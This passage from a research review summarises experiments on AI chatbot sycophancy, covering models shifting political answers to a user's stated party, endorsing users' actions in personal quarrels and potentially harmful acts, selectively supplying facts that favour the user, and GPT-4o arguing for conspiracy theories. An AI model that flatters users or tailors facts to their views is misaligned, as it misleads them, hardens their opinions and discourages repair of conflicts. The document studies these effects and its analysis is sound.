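A single message stating the user's party allegiance can have a large effect on a model's answers. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans disagree. With no introduction, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70 to 77 percent of the questions. When the user first wrote "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", the share fell to between 14 and 43 percent. Introducing the user as a progressive Democrat raised it to between 85 and 93 percent.

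On the researchers' main measure, the shift to the right was eight times as large as the shift to the left. This may be because the models' usual answers were already so close to those of Democrats that they had little room to move left. Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge that the introduction might also have worked partly as a request for a conservative answer. Still, the answers did not always become extreme. On a separate political test scored from −2 (left) to +2 (right), GPT-5's score moved from about −1.07 to +0.47.

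A user's party label and stated opinion can affect a model differently. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on political dilemmas and found that a model's sensitivity to the label did not necessarily predict its sensitivity to the opinion. When a user revealed both, the combined effect was generally smaller than the sum of the separate effects. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) found that politically loaded wording and premises also shifted the positions of ten models. An audit in which users argue at length without naming their party may therefore rank models differently from one in which users state their party at the start.

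*Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, the November 2025 study of custom instructions and memory, gave ChatGPT-4o a user's opinions on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination, which were typical of either a Republican or a Democrat. The eight questions that followed were about other subjects. When asked for three ways to improve the world, ChatGPT suggested church programmes and secure borders to the Republican with custom instructions, and climate action and education for girls to the Democrat. But it gave both much the same description of the effects of climate change, and told them that voter registration is necessary.

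The study collected only one answer to most questions, so chance could explain many of the differences. It found that with memory, the answers for the Republican and the Democrat shared 24 percent of their distinct words. The two sets of answers for the Republican, one using memory and the other custom instructions, shared 23 percent, although they were meant to reflect the same politics.

ChatGPT also argued back while the researchers were creating the Republican's memory. It answered messages against diversity programmes and vaccination with strong counterarguments, and it had not saved the opinions after 20 messages on the first topic and 10 on the second. The researchers had to tell it explicitly to remember them.

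Models can adapt more to a user as a conversation gets longer, but not equally for all users. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) tested models in five-turn conversations with simulated users. The models adopted left-wing users' arguments 48 percent of the time on the first turn and 82 percent on the fifth, but adopted radical right-wing users' arguments only 19 percent of the time on the fifth. The models may have agreed with many of the left-wing arguments from the start. If so, their agreement would look like sycophancy to an auditor who saw only the conversations with left-wing users.

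## Experiments on searching for information with a chatbot

Real people choose their own questions, unlike simulated users, who follow a researcher's script. Suppose Ruth asks a chatbot, "How do bypasses hurt small shops?" The answer could be one-sided for three reasons. She asked only about harm, so even an accurate reply will mostly describe harm. She gets a single summary instead of a page of links, so she may never see a headline that contradicts it. And the model may be slanted, either against bypasses in general or towards her opinion through sycophancy.

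The question, the summary and the slant need different remedies. Even if a company removed all sycophancy from its model, Ruth would still get a list of harms if she asked for one.

### What people ask a chatbot

Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, tested whether people ask more slanted questions of a chatbot than of a search engine. (This is a different Sharma from the one who studied sycophancy in Claude 2.) They assigned each of 115 Americans one of three disputed topics: universal health care, cancelling student debt, or federal funding for "sanctuary cities", which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement. Participants rated their opinion on a six-point scale with no midpoint, so everyone had to take a side. They then made at least three searches and wrote a short essay.

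The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three tools. Forty people used a search engine that listed articles, 38 used a chatbot running on GPT-4 (June 2023 version), and 37 used the same chatbot with links to its sources. All three tools drew on the same 47 documents per topic, with 18 in favour, 20 against and 9 neutral. The researchers also instructed the chatbot to stay neutral, and participants saw no more bias in it than in the search engine. Because the model's slant was largely removed, the experiment could show whether a chat window changes what people ask.

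The researchers labelled each of the 391 queries as confirming the person's existing view, opposing it, or neither. If someone favoured funding sanctuary cities, a question about the benefits of funding them counted as confirming. Each person's score was the percentage of confirming queries minus the percentage of opposing ones, so someone with three confirming queries and two opposing ones would score 60 − 40 = 20 points.

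In a second experiment, 148 new participants used a deliberately biased chatbot. It drew only on neutral documents and those from one side, and the researchers instructed it to favour that side. About half of the participants used a chatbot that favoured their own side, and the rest used one that favoured the opposite side. The researchers compared them with the 75 people who had used the neutral chatbot in the first experiment.

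| Tool | Lead of confirming over opposing queries | Lead of own-side over other-side sentences in the essay | Attitude change towards own side (six-point scale) | Extra agreement with an own-side article (five-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine | 1.5 points | 35 points | 0.03 | 0.80 |
| Neutral chatbot | 15.0 points | 35 points | 0.08 | 1.79 |
| Neutral chatbot with source links | 16.2 points | 35 points | −0.08 | 1.89 |
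| Chatbot biased towards the user's view | 42.9 points | 52 points | 0.27 | 2.44 |
| Chatbot biased against the user's view | 12.3 points | 16 points | 0.08 | 1.51 |

People asked the neutral chatbot more slanted questions. Since they sent about 3.5 messages each, a 15-point lead is about one extra confirming question for every two people. Sharma and colleagues suggest that conversation encourages people to express opinions they would leave out of a keyword search. One participant who asked about student debt began by calling American colleges "disgusting overpriced and greedy".

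However, people who use a search engine also choose which results to open. On average, participants opened 4.48 articles that supported their view and 3.28 that opposed it. Of the opened articles that took a side, 58 percent supported the reader's view, a lead of about 15 points over opposing articles. The lead was similar in the chatbot users' questions. Comparing only queries therefore makes search engine users' reading look more balanced than it was.

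Participants' attitudes hardly changed with any of the neutral tools, and their essays were equally one-sided in all three groups. But when they read two new articles afterwards, one on each side, chatbot users favoured the article on their own side by about twice as much as search engine users did. This could be an early sign of entrenchment that the attitude scale missed, or it could be chance, since the groups were small. The result is also hard to reconcile with the essays. Source links made no clear difference, perhaps because people clicked fewer than one link every two sessions.

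A chatbot that took the user's side had larger effects. Participants asked far more confirming questions, although the chatbot may have prompted some of them. One participant wrote "Yeah, give me that information please" and then asked for the arguments in favour of sanctuary cities, apparently in reply to an offer. Attitudes moved about a quarter of a point further towards the user's original side, but the difference from the neutral chatbot fell just short of significance. Participants did not rate the agreeable chatbot as significantly more biased than the neutral one, but they noticed the bias when it went against them.

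The opposing chatbot did not lead people to ask about the other side or change their minds. People who used it did include more of the other side's arguments in their essays than the neutral group, but the difference was borderline. The neutral group also came from the earlier experiment, so people were not randomly assigned between it and the biased chatbots. The comparison between the two biased chatbots is more reliable, and it showed clear differences in questions, essays and agreement.

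### Later tests with newer models

GPT-4 from 2023 is out of date, and later studies have repeated only parts of this experiment. In the closest one, *Search or Chat?* (Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues, 2026), 194 people researched a familiar debate, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, using either a search engine or a chatbot running on GPT-5 mini. Before and after their research, they listed arguments for and against and rated their own opinion.

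| Outcome | Chatbot | Search engine |
|---|---|---|
| New arguments listed afterwards | 2.77 | 2.58 |
| Quality of reasoning (0 to 4) | 2.82 | 2.85 |
| Opinion unchanged | 66.3% | 67.7% |
| Opinion strengthened | 16.3% | 17.7% |
| Opinion weakened | 12.2% | 11.5% |
| Switched sides | 5.1% | 3.1% |

Chatbot users also spent longer on the task, about eight minutes compared with five and a half. None of these differences suggests that the chatbot hardened people's views, but Yu and colleagues did not label the questions by slant, so their results neither support nor contradict the finding that people ask chatbots more confirming questions. Most of their participants lived in Sub-Saharan Africa, and the study was too small to detect slight differences.

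An experiment on choosing live events gives better evidence that people still ask newer models narrow questions. In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (Allu and Kagan, 2026), residents of New York and New Jersey searched several thousand events for one they would like to attend, with a chance to win tickets to it. Some used menus of event types and dates, some used only a chatbot, and some had both. People who had only the chatbot often asked for kinds of events that the catalogue didn't contain, and they searched too narrowly. Those who had both tools valued the event they chose about 22 percent more. The choice of model (GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4) made no difference.

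Allu and Kagan call this an echo chamber, because an empty text box shows users only what they already thought to ask for. The same could happen to Ruth, who associates the bypass with lost trade and may never ask about noise or road deaths. But someone who searches only for jazz isn't defending a belief, so the experiment shows how a chat window can narrow a search, not that it strengthens an opinion. People who already had a particular artist, team or venue in mind did just as well with the chatbot.

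### From a slanted question to a different drink

Slanted questions affect ordinary search engines too. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with 9,906 people in total. The paper uses "narrow search effect" to mean that people word their searches to fit what they already believe, the search tool returns results that fit the wording, and people's beliefs then change less than they would have after a broader search.

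In a test of the first step, 768 people rated their beliefs on subjects such as caffeine, crime and nuclear energy, and wrote the terms they would use to search Google. Most terms were neutral, with between 9 and 34 percent leaning one way, depending on the subject. The direction of a term correlated only weakly with the writer's belief, at between 0.13 and 0.24. The correlation rose to 0.34 when people picked a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8 percent of this group said they had worded the search to confirm what they believed, so most slanted wording seems to be unintentional.

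To test the effect of the wording, Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned participants to search Google for either "caffeine health benefits" or "caffeine health risks". The two groups should have started with similar beliefs on average, but after searching, their beliefs differed by 1.08 standard deviations, a large effect. For five other topics, the difference ranged from 0.29 standard deviations for crime rates to 1.39 for nuclear energy.

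The words alone might have caused this difference, since typing "risks" could bring risks to mind or hint at what the researchers expected. In a further test, 251 people received a search term about caffeine's benefits, its risks or both, but all saw the same results, taken from the search for both. Their beliefs did not differ, so the earlier gap must have come from the pages that Google returned. Together, these tests show that the wording of a search can affect beliefs through the results it brings up, since the search engine and the subject stayed the same.

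The effect can also extend to people's behaviour. In a laboratory, 346 students in the Netherlands searched for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine, then chose an energy drink to take home. Of those who had read about benefits, 52 percent chose the caffeinated version, compared with 36 percent of those who had read about risks.

Chatbots gave similar results. Leung and Urminsky showed 774 people an answer that ChatGPT 3.5 had written to one of two opposite queries. For petrol prices, crime rates and nuclear energy, beliefs afterwards differed between the two groups by about half a standard deviation, even though the answers acknowledged the other side. The effect was smaller than Google's for nuclear energy, larger for crime and about the same for petrol prices, so the chatbot was not consistently worse. The caffeine effect also appeared with a GPT-4 version of Microsoft's Bing,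 which sometimes broadened a query before searching, for example from "nuclear energy is good" to "nuclear energy pros and cons".

Assigned searches show how much a slanted question can matter, but they exaggerate its effect in ordinary use, where most people's questions are neutral. Another of the caffeine studies, in which 751 people rated their beliefs and wrote a search term, gives a better idea of the everyday effect. Half then searched with their own term, while the others had to search for "caffeine health benefits and risks". Each additional point of initial belief was associated with 0.64 additional points of final belief among people who used their own term, compared with 0.55 among those assigned the broad search.

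On these figures, two people who began 4 points apart would end about 2.6 points apart after searching in their own words and 2.2 points apart after the broad search. Some of this convergence would happen without any search, because people who give an extreme rating tend to give a milder one the second time. The slant of people's search terms explained less than a tenth of the link between their beliefs before and after, so most of the link had other causes, such as what they already knew about caffeine.

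### One summary instead of many links

A slanted summary can change opinions even when the reader hasn't asked a question. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025), 2,004 Americans looked at a mock search results page about raw milk, fluoride in water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page listed twelve results, with four about benefits, four about harms and four neutral. Some pages also included a 100-word summary of those results written by GPT-4o, which had been instructed to cover only the benefits or only the harms.

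Both kinds of summary moved attitudes by about 0.4 points on a six-point scale, or roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, towards the side the summary presented. Every fact in the summaries also appeared elsewhere on the page, so the effect came from which facts they picked out. Summaries of benefits had more influence on people who knew little about the subject. Putting a summary at the top of the page instead of the middle strengthened the effect on attitudes, but this was clear only for summaries of harms.

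This experiment rules out the reader's question as a cause, because participants didn't type one. It does not fully separate the other two causes, because no page had a balanced summary. It shows that a slanted summary moves people towards its slant, but not whether people rely more on a summary than on an equally slanted list of links. Participants also couldn't open any of the search results, which may have made the summary more influential.

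Summaries may also affect how much people learn. Yu and colleagues cite experiments by Melumad and Yun with 10,462 participants, in which people who learned from a language model's summaries developed shallower knowledge than those who used web search. The summary readers also later gave advice that was less likely to persuade others. Someone who has read one summary may not know what it left out, though shallow knowledge is not necessarily one-sided.

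Readers may also fail to notice when a single answer is false. In an early study, *The Chat-Chamber Effect* (Jacob, Kerrigan and Bastos, 2025), 114 people in India and Ireland used either Google or ChatGPT 3.5, an old model that often invented names, to find out which openly LGBTQ politicians had held office. In India, 24 of 25 Google users correctly answered a question about state legislators, compared with 3 of 25 ChatGPT users. In later interviews, 10 of 12 Google users and 2 of 11 ChatGPT users said they had checked their answers.

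Some people believed false answers because they seemed to fit their expectations. ChatGPT told one participant that a politician was gay, and the participant found this convincing because the man had long hair and no beard. It told another that India had four openly LGBTQ members of parliament, when it had none, and the participant thought this natural given the country's growing acceptance of LGBTQ people. Jacob and colleagues use the term "Chat-Chamber" for this combination of false but agreeable information and a failure to check it.

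The evidence for the "agreeable" part is weak. Of the 22 wrong answers about state legislators, 16 said that India had never elected an LGBTQ one, which is not obviously what a mostly liberal group of participants would have liked to hear. The difference in checking is also partly due to the tools themselves, because Google users often had to open several sites to find any answer. The experiment changed both the accuracy of the information and its presentation, so it cannot separate their effects.

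Newer chatbots can search the web and cite pages, but people may still not check the answers. Yazan and colleagues (2026) found that people kept relying on a chatbot's answers even when they could also search the web themselves. Whether they checked an answer depended mainly on how much they already trusted chatbots, not on the answer itself. A warm conversational style made people more likely to agree with the chatbot when it was wrong.

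### Broader answers to narrow questions

Getting people to ask less slanted questions may give them less slanted information, but Leung and Urminsky had limited success with this. Prompting people to search a second time did not weaken the link between their initial and final beliefs. In another study, they encouraged some participants, before they searched, to consider how the opposite search might have affected them. This roughly halved the gap between those who looked up the benefits of caffeine and those who looked up the risks, from 1.67 points to 0.87.

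The alternative to changing the question is to broaden the answer. Leung and Urminsky built two versions of a chatbot on top of ChatGPT and had 793 people ask one of them, in their own words, how age affects mental ability. They instructed one version to give the most relevant and accurate answer, and the other to give a balanced view, with pros and cons and several perspectives. Both kept their answers to about 250 words. Because everyone chose their own question and received a single short answer, the experiment isolates the effect of the answer's breadth.

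People who received the broad answers had a more positive view of ageing afterwards (3.98) than the others (3.40). They rated the answers about as useful and relevant as the other group did. A similar test with a search engine mixed results for people's own search terms with results for a broader search, and users again rated them as equally useful. In a separate survey of 101 people, 84 percent said they would be interested in a "Search Broadly" button.

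Leung and Urminsky describe these changes as belief updating, but a higher average doesn't show that people became less attached to their earlier views. The broad version may have been more positive about old age, which could have raised everyone's rating by the same amount and left their disagreements as large as before. The study in which people searched for both the benefits and risks of caffeine is better evidence that broader information reduces the influence of earlier beliefs, but the effect was modest. People also change their minds fairly easily on the topics studied, and Leung and Urminsky expect less effect on politically divisive ones.

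Broader information is not always better, either. Someone who asks when the Eiffel Tower opens does not need to know its height, and a broader search can turn up false claims that a narrow one would have missed. A chatbot that always gave pros and cons could also make a refuted claim, such as the claim that vaccines cause autism, seem open to debate.

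## Experiments with chatbots told to agree or to challenge

The search experiment by Sharma, Liao and Xiao was too small to settle whether a chatbot that takes the user's side hardens opinions. In larger experiments since then, researchers have used a hidden system prompt to instruct a chatbot to agree with people or to challenge them, assigned each participant to one version at random, and compared what people thought afterwards. Because the assignment is random, researchers can reasonably attribute any clear difference between the groups to the chatbot's manner. These experiments don't measure how often ordinary chatbots behave like either version.

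### Political opinions after a short chat

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three such experiments with 3,285 people in total. The first had 1,083 American participants in four groups, which Hedrih (2026) describes in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. Three groups discussed gun control with GPT-4o, which was told to affirm the participant's perspective in one group, told to question it in another, and given no special instructions in the third. The control group talked to a chatbot about owning cats and dogs. Everyone rated their support for gun control, and their certainty about it, before and after the chat.

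The second experiment repeated this with 1,019 people, the newer GPT-5, and three other topics: abortion, immigration and universal health care. The third, with 1,183 people, used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini.

Attitude extremity is the distance between a person's view and the midpoint of the scale. Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, gives the main effect sizes:

| Chatbot | Effect on extremity | Effect on certainty |
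|---|---|---|
| Told to agree | +2.68 percentage points | +4.04 percentage points |
| Told to challenge | −2.28 percentage points | lower |
| No special instructions | no significant increase | – |

These shifts are small, but they came from one brief conversation. If Ruth and Derek each moved 2.68 points further from the midpoint, the gap between them would grow by about 5.4 points on a 100-point scale. If each had talked to the challenging chatbot instead, the gap would shrink by about 4.6 points. The comparison with cats and dogs means that the agreeable chatbot pushed people outwards rather than just failing to pull them in.

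Rathje and colleagues had expected the uninstructed chatbot to make people more extreme too, according to Iyer, but it did not do so to a significant degree. It may still have had some effect, since one half as large as the agreeable chatbot's would have been hard to detect. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that the ordinary product affects people the way the agreeable version does, at least on politics.

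### Selected facts change opinions more than praise does

An agreeable chatbot can validate the user and supply facts that favour the user's side. To separate these effects, Rathje and colleagues' third experiment had some chatbots give facts and others only validate or disagree. Among the chatbots that gave facts, the agreeable one left people with more extreme views than the disagreeable one. Iyer reports no such difference among the chatbots that gave no facts. Validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation.

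Removing every compliment from a chatbot's replies could therefore leave most of the effect on opinions in place. The result also fits the simulations by Chandra and colleagues, in which a flattering chatbot could mislead Irene just by choosing which true reports to give her.

Facts can also weaken a person's beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to describe it and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then tried to talk them out of it over three rounds of conversation, while a control group chatted about something unrelated. Belief fell by about 20 percent on average, so someone who started at 80 out of 100 would typically end at about 64. Most of the effect remained two months later.

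The model could respond to each person's own evidence because that evidence was in its context. The kind of personal detail that helps a chatbot flatter Nadia would also help it find the argument most likely to change her mind.

Follow-up experiments suggest that the facts produced most of the effect here too. In *Just the facts* (2025), the same three researchers found that the effect largely disappeared when they told the model to persuade people without evidence. Boissin and colleagues (2025) found that the dialogues worked about equally well when participants thought they were talking to a human expert.

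In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had 2,724 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which the researchers instructed to argue either for or against it. The model raised belief when arguing for the theory about as much as it lowered belief when arguing against it, and OpenAI's built-in safeguards did little to prevent the increase. Participants also rated the chatbot that promoted the theory more favourably than the one that argued against it. Because participants started out unsure, the experiment shows that a chatbot can create such a belief, but not how much it can strengthen one that someone already holds.

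A second, corrective conversation undid the new beliefs. Instructing the model to use only accurate information also made it much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. This instruction would probably help less on a subject like gun control. Few true facts support a false conspiracy theory, but plenty support each side of the gun control debate, so a chatbot could be accurate while mentioning only the facts that suit the user.

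### How often models side with people who ask for advice

Personal quarrels differ from politics in that only one side is present. If a man asks a chatbot whether he treated his sister badly, the chatbot has only his account. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in Science in March 2026, studied this situation in two steps. They first measured how often 11 models endorsed what people had done, and then tested how such endorsement affects the person who receives it. (Myra Cheng is not the Cheng who wrote the economic model with Reshidi.)

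Their best-known result is that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", which is a difference in percentage points. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* wrongly reports that a model is 49 percent more likely than a person to take the user's side. On 3,027 general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action in 39 percent of the answers that took a clear position. The models did so in about 87 percent, a gap of 48 points, which makes them more than twice as likely to endorse it. According to Stanford (2026), the headline figure combines these requests with a set of Reddit posts, where the gap was 51 points. The Decoder reports that individual models' gaps on the general requests ranged from 38 points for Mistral-7B to 55 for a Llama model.

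"Clear position" matters a great deal here, because most answers didn't take one. The 2025 preprint of the study, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, lists how many answers were left over, which makes it possible to work out each verdict as a share of all answers:

| Who answered | Endorsed the action | Objected to it | Endorsements as a share of clear positions |
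|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12% | 19% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 11% | 3% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 18% | 5% | 79% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 28% | 7% | 80% |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 4% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 19% | 2% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40% | 2% | 94% |

Mistral-7B endorsed people's actions slightly less often than other people did, and its score is high only because it hardly ever objected. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 endorsed actions far more often, but all the models rarely told anyone that they had done something wrong. This may contribute more to an echo chamber than the endorsements do, because the user seldom meets rebuttal.

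The human answers came from professional advice columnists and top-voted Reddit comments, not from friends of the person asking. The models are now old, since Cheng and colleagues tested them between March and August 2025.

The Reddit posts were 2,000 stories whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. One writer had found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish hanging from a tree. Reddit users said the writer should have taken the rubbish home, while GPT-4o praised the intention to clean up. On average, the models cleared the writer in 51 percent of these cases. The human figure is zero because the researchers selected only posts whose writers Reddit had blamed, and random verdicts would also clear about half of them. Telling leniency from bad judgement would also require the models' verdicts on people whom Reddit had cleared.

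A third set contained 6,560 sentences that mentioned something potentially harmful, such as forging a former supervisor's signature. Among answers that took a clear position, Qwen2.5-7B endorsed the action in 22 percent and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in 29 percent, compared with 67 percent for GPT-4o and 71 percent for DeepSeek-V3. There was no human comparison for these sentences.

### Being told you were right in a quarrel

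Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four Reddit dilemmas. In one, a man announces his wife's pregnancy at a family Christmas in the home of a sister-in-law who had a miscarriage three weeks earlier. Participants read a reply saying either that they had done nothing wrong or that they had done something wrong. They then rated from 1 to 7 how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the damage.

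In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their past with GPT-4o for eight rounds. One version had instructions to treat the participants' actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", the other had instructions to treat them as the opposite, and both were polite.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right, agreeable minus disapproving reply | Willingness to make amends, agreeable minus disapproving reply |
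|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, with a warm or a neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dilemma, with the reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when the quarrel was real, perhaps because people know more about their own lives than about an invented family Christmas, and already have opinions about them. Even so, a one-point effect on a seven-point scale is large for eight short exchanges. Cheng and colleagues also found that 75 percent of participants who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault when writing to the other person in the dilemma, compared with 50 percent of those who had read an agreeable one.

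One likely reason is that the agreeable chatbot kept the conversation on the user. In the live chats, it asked the user to consider the other person's point of view in fewer than 10 percent of its replies, while the disapproving version did this much more often. This resembles perspective sycophancy, although this chatbot also openly took the user's side.

A warm tone made no difference to these judgements. Participants trusted the reply less when they were told that an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much. Labels on AI advice may therefore do little to protect people from flattery.

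All of these differences are between a chatbot that told users they were right and one that told them they were wrong. No participants discussed their conflict with a neutral chatbot or went without a chatbot. The reported 25 percent increase in the live chats implies average ratings of roughly 4.2 after the disapproving version and 5.2 after the agreeable one. If people would have rated themselves 5.2 without any conversation, the agreeable chatbot changed nothing and the disapproving one made them more contrite. If they would have said 4.2, the agreeable chatbot caused the whole difference. The abstract's statement that sycophantic AI "reduced" people's willingness to repair conflicts assumes something closer to the second case. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the missing baseline and explain that people often took "neutral" replies as approval.

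The live chats also had no outside judgment of who was right. The researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous disputes, such as leaving a sibling out of a small party, so some participants had probably behaved well. Telling those people they had done nothing wrong would be accurate, and the disapproving chatbot would mislead them. Only the imagined dilemmas, where Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong, show people becoming more confident they were right when others thought they weren't.

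A later set of experiments does include a neutral chatbot. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people, one of which followed people through three weeks of use. The neutral chatbot presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing, and two of the studies added a chatbot that challenged people. The outcome in the title is how people feel about dealing with other humans rather than how sure they are of an opinion, but it could still matter for echo chambers. Most people hear from friends and relatives when they are wrong, and someone who finds those people more tiring than a chatbot may hear it less often.

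### People like the agreeable version and think it is fair

In all of these projects, people preferred the chatbot that agreed with them. Participants in Rathje and colleagues' experiments chose to talk to it when they had the option. In Cheng and colleagues' live chats, people rated the agreeable version's replies about 9 percent higher in quality, trusted it 8 to 9 percent more, and were 13 percent more inclined to use it again for similar questions.

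Cheng and colleagues conclude that companies have little reason to reduce sycophancy, because it keeps users coming back. The experiments support only part of this. They compared a chatbot told to agree with one told to find fault, and people enjoyed the fault-finding one less, as one would expect. That doesn't show that users want more flattery than ordinary chatbots already give. Conlon and Schwardmann tested a more sycophantic version of an ordinary chatbot and found evidence that users don't want it.

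The preference is more worrying because people don't seem to notice the agreeable chatbot's bias. Rathje and colleagues found that people saw the agreeable chatbot as unbiased and the disagreeable one as highly biased, although both had instructions to take a side. Cheng and colleagues found something similar in participants' comments on the live chats. About 7 percent of people who had talked to the agreeable version spontaneously described it as objective or fair, compared with about 8 percent for the disapproving version, a difference that could easily be chance.

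People can recognise flattery when a researcher asks them about it. In an experiment for *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated chatbots set up to be sycophantic 2.32 standard deviations more sycophantic than restrained ones, a very large difference for this kind of research. The difference was largest for uncritical agreement and smallest for excited language.

These findings are compatible if people treat flattery and bias as separate faults. Ruth might notice that a chatbot is flattering her and still think its six arguments against the bypass are a fair account, because they match what she already believes. How the chatbot flatters also matters. The University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* describes research by Sun and Wang in which people often recognised excessive praise, but found a chatbot more authentic when it kept a neutral tone and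 quietly moved its position towards theirs.

If so, users are worst at noticing the behaviour that changes their opinions most. In the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, the one-sided facts were what changed opinions, and a chatbot can present those without complimenting the user. Conlon and Schwardmann assume in their model that users know roughly how much slant to correct for. People who see no slant in a chatbot that agrees with them would have no reason to correct for any, though the experiments didn't test whether participants discounted its arguments without saying so.

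### Which version does an ordinary chatbot resemble?

Experiments with chatbots told to agree or to challenge show how that behavior can affect people. The effects of ordinary use also depend on how closely ordinary chatbots match that behavior, and the evidence on this varies by topic.

Hall and Hart's experiment, published in Computers in Human Behavior in October 2026, suggests that they come very close when people want relationship advice. *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* ("It is people who choose the AI that agrees with them") (Lee, 2026) describes how 438 people each picked a relationship problem that was bothering them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. The first validated their thinking, the second challenged it, and the third was a popular model in its default state.

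People who talked to the validating chatbot liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more. They also wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more depth, which Hall and Hart interpret as a sign of greater mental effort. The default chatbot had much the same effect as the validating one on liking, enjoyment and effort.

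Lee takes this to mean that today's chatbots already tend to flatter users. That may be right, but people could enjoy a default chatbot just as much without it agreeing with them as often, because it is courteous and useful. They could also write less to it because it doesn't keep asking them to defend themselves. "Learned more" is the participants' own impression, not a test result, and the outcomes Lee describes don't include a change of mind about the relationship.

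To compare the replies directly, Cheng and colleagues gave ordinary GPT-4o and GPT-5 the transcripts of their live chats and had the models write the next reply. Both endorsed users' actions about as often as the agreeable version did, and far more often than the disapproving one. This is better evidence that the agreeable version was realistic. However, after the first exchange, each transcript already contained replies from one of the instructed chatbots, which may have influenced the models' replies.

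Outside personal advice, the results for uninstructed chatbots are mixed. In the number puzzle in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, the uninstructed chatbot had much the same effect on people as the one told to confirm their guesses. On gun control, the agreeable version of GPT-4o had a clear effect on how extreme people's views were, but ordinary GPT-4o had no clear effect.

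Some of this may come from training. Companies have a commercial reason to keep a chatbot even-handed about abortion or guns, because half their customers would object to a slant. They get no such complaints when it sides with a user against an absent sister-in-law. The user's message also matters more in a quarrel, because it is the model's only source of information about the Christmas dinner, whereas the training data includes thousands of arguments about gun control from which the model can supply the other side.

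The instructed versions are also more consistent than ordinary chatbots. A system prompt to agree applies to every reply, whereas an ordinary model might support Nadia's view of her landlord in one message and correct her figures in the next. The researchers also chose the chatbot, the subject and the length of the conversation. Someone at home can change the subject after the first objection, or open a new chat and ask again.

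## Experiments comparing an ordinary chatbot with no chatbot

The most direct way to test whether chatbot conversations create echo chambers is to give some people an ordinary chatbot, give others none, and compare their views afterwards. The second group indicates what the first would have thought without the chatbot. The comparison measures the net effect of everything in the conversation, including the flattery, the facts and the extra time to think, so it can't easily show which of these mattered.

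### Thirty decisions, with and without a chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann ran the broadest experiment of this kind in March 2026, with about 1,500 American adults. Each person faced ten tasks drawn at random from a set of 30. Other economists had assembled the set for a different study, so Conlon and Schwardmann could not pick tasks to favour a particular result. Some tasks, such as working out a tax bill, had a right answer. Others, such as dividing $1,000 between savings and shares or deciding how much of a contest winner's prize to give to the loser, depended on taste or values.

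Participants read about a task and said which way they were leaning. The software then randomly assigned them to decide straight away, talk to a baseline chatbot first, or talk to a more sycophantic one first. Everyone went through all three conditions over the ten tasks. The chatbots ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, and a typical conversation lasted three minutes. Each conversation opened with a prewritten message that described the task and stated the person's leaning. Most people sent it unchanged. The baseline chatbot had instructions to keep the conversation friendly and concise. The more sycophantic one had the same instructions plus a sentence telling it to help people "feel confident in the way they're leaning".

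| Measure | Baseline chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the chatbot's arguments that supported the person's leaning | 62% | 77% |
| Extra chance of raising an argument if it supported the leaning | 29 points | 59 points |
| Gap between the choices of opposite-leaning people | −0.22 | −0.03 (no clear change) |
| Gap in their confidence about which side was right | −0.07 | +0.12 |
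| Certainty about the final choice, on matters of preference | +0.13 | +0.20 |
| Size of errors, on tasks with a right answer | −0.12 | −0.10 |

The last four rows give the difference from deciding without a chatbot, in standard deviations. Among people who decided alone, those who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 1.03 standard deviations apart. The baseline chatbot narrowed that gap by about a fifth, and the two sides moved towards each other by almost equal amounts.

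The gap shrank in 25 of the 30 tasks, and ten of these decreases were significant by a lenient statistical standard. The only significant increase was in a task about how much people would pay for coffee. Across 30 tasks, chance alone would produce one or two significant results in each direction, so it could easily explain the coffee result but not the ten decreases.

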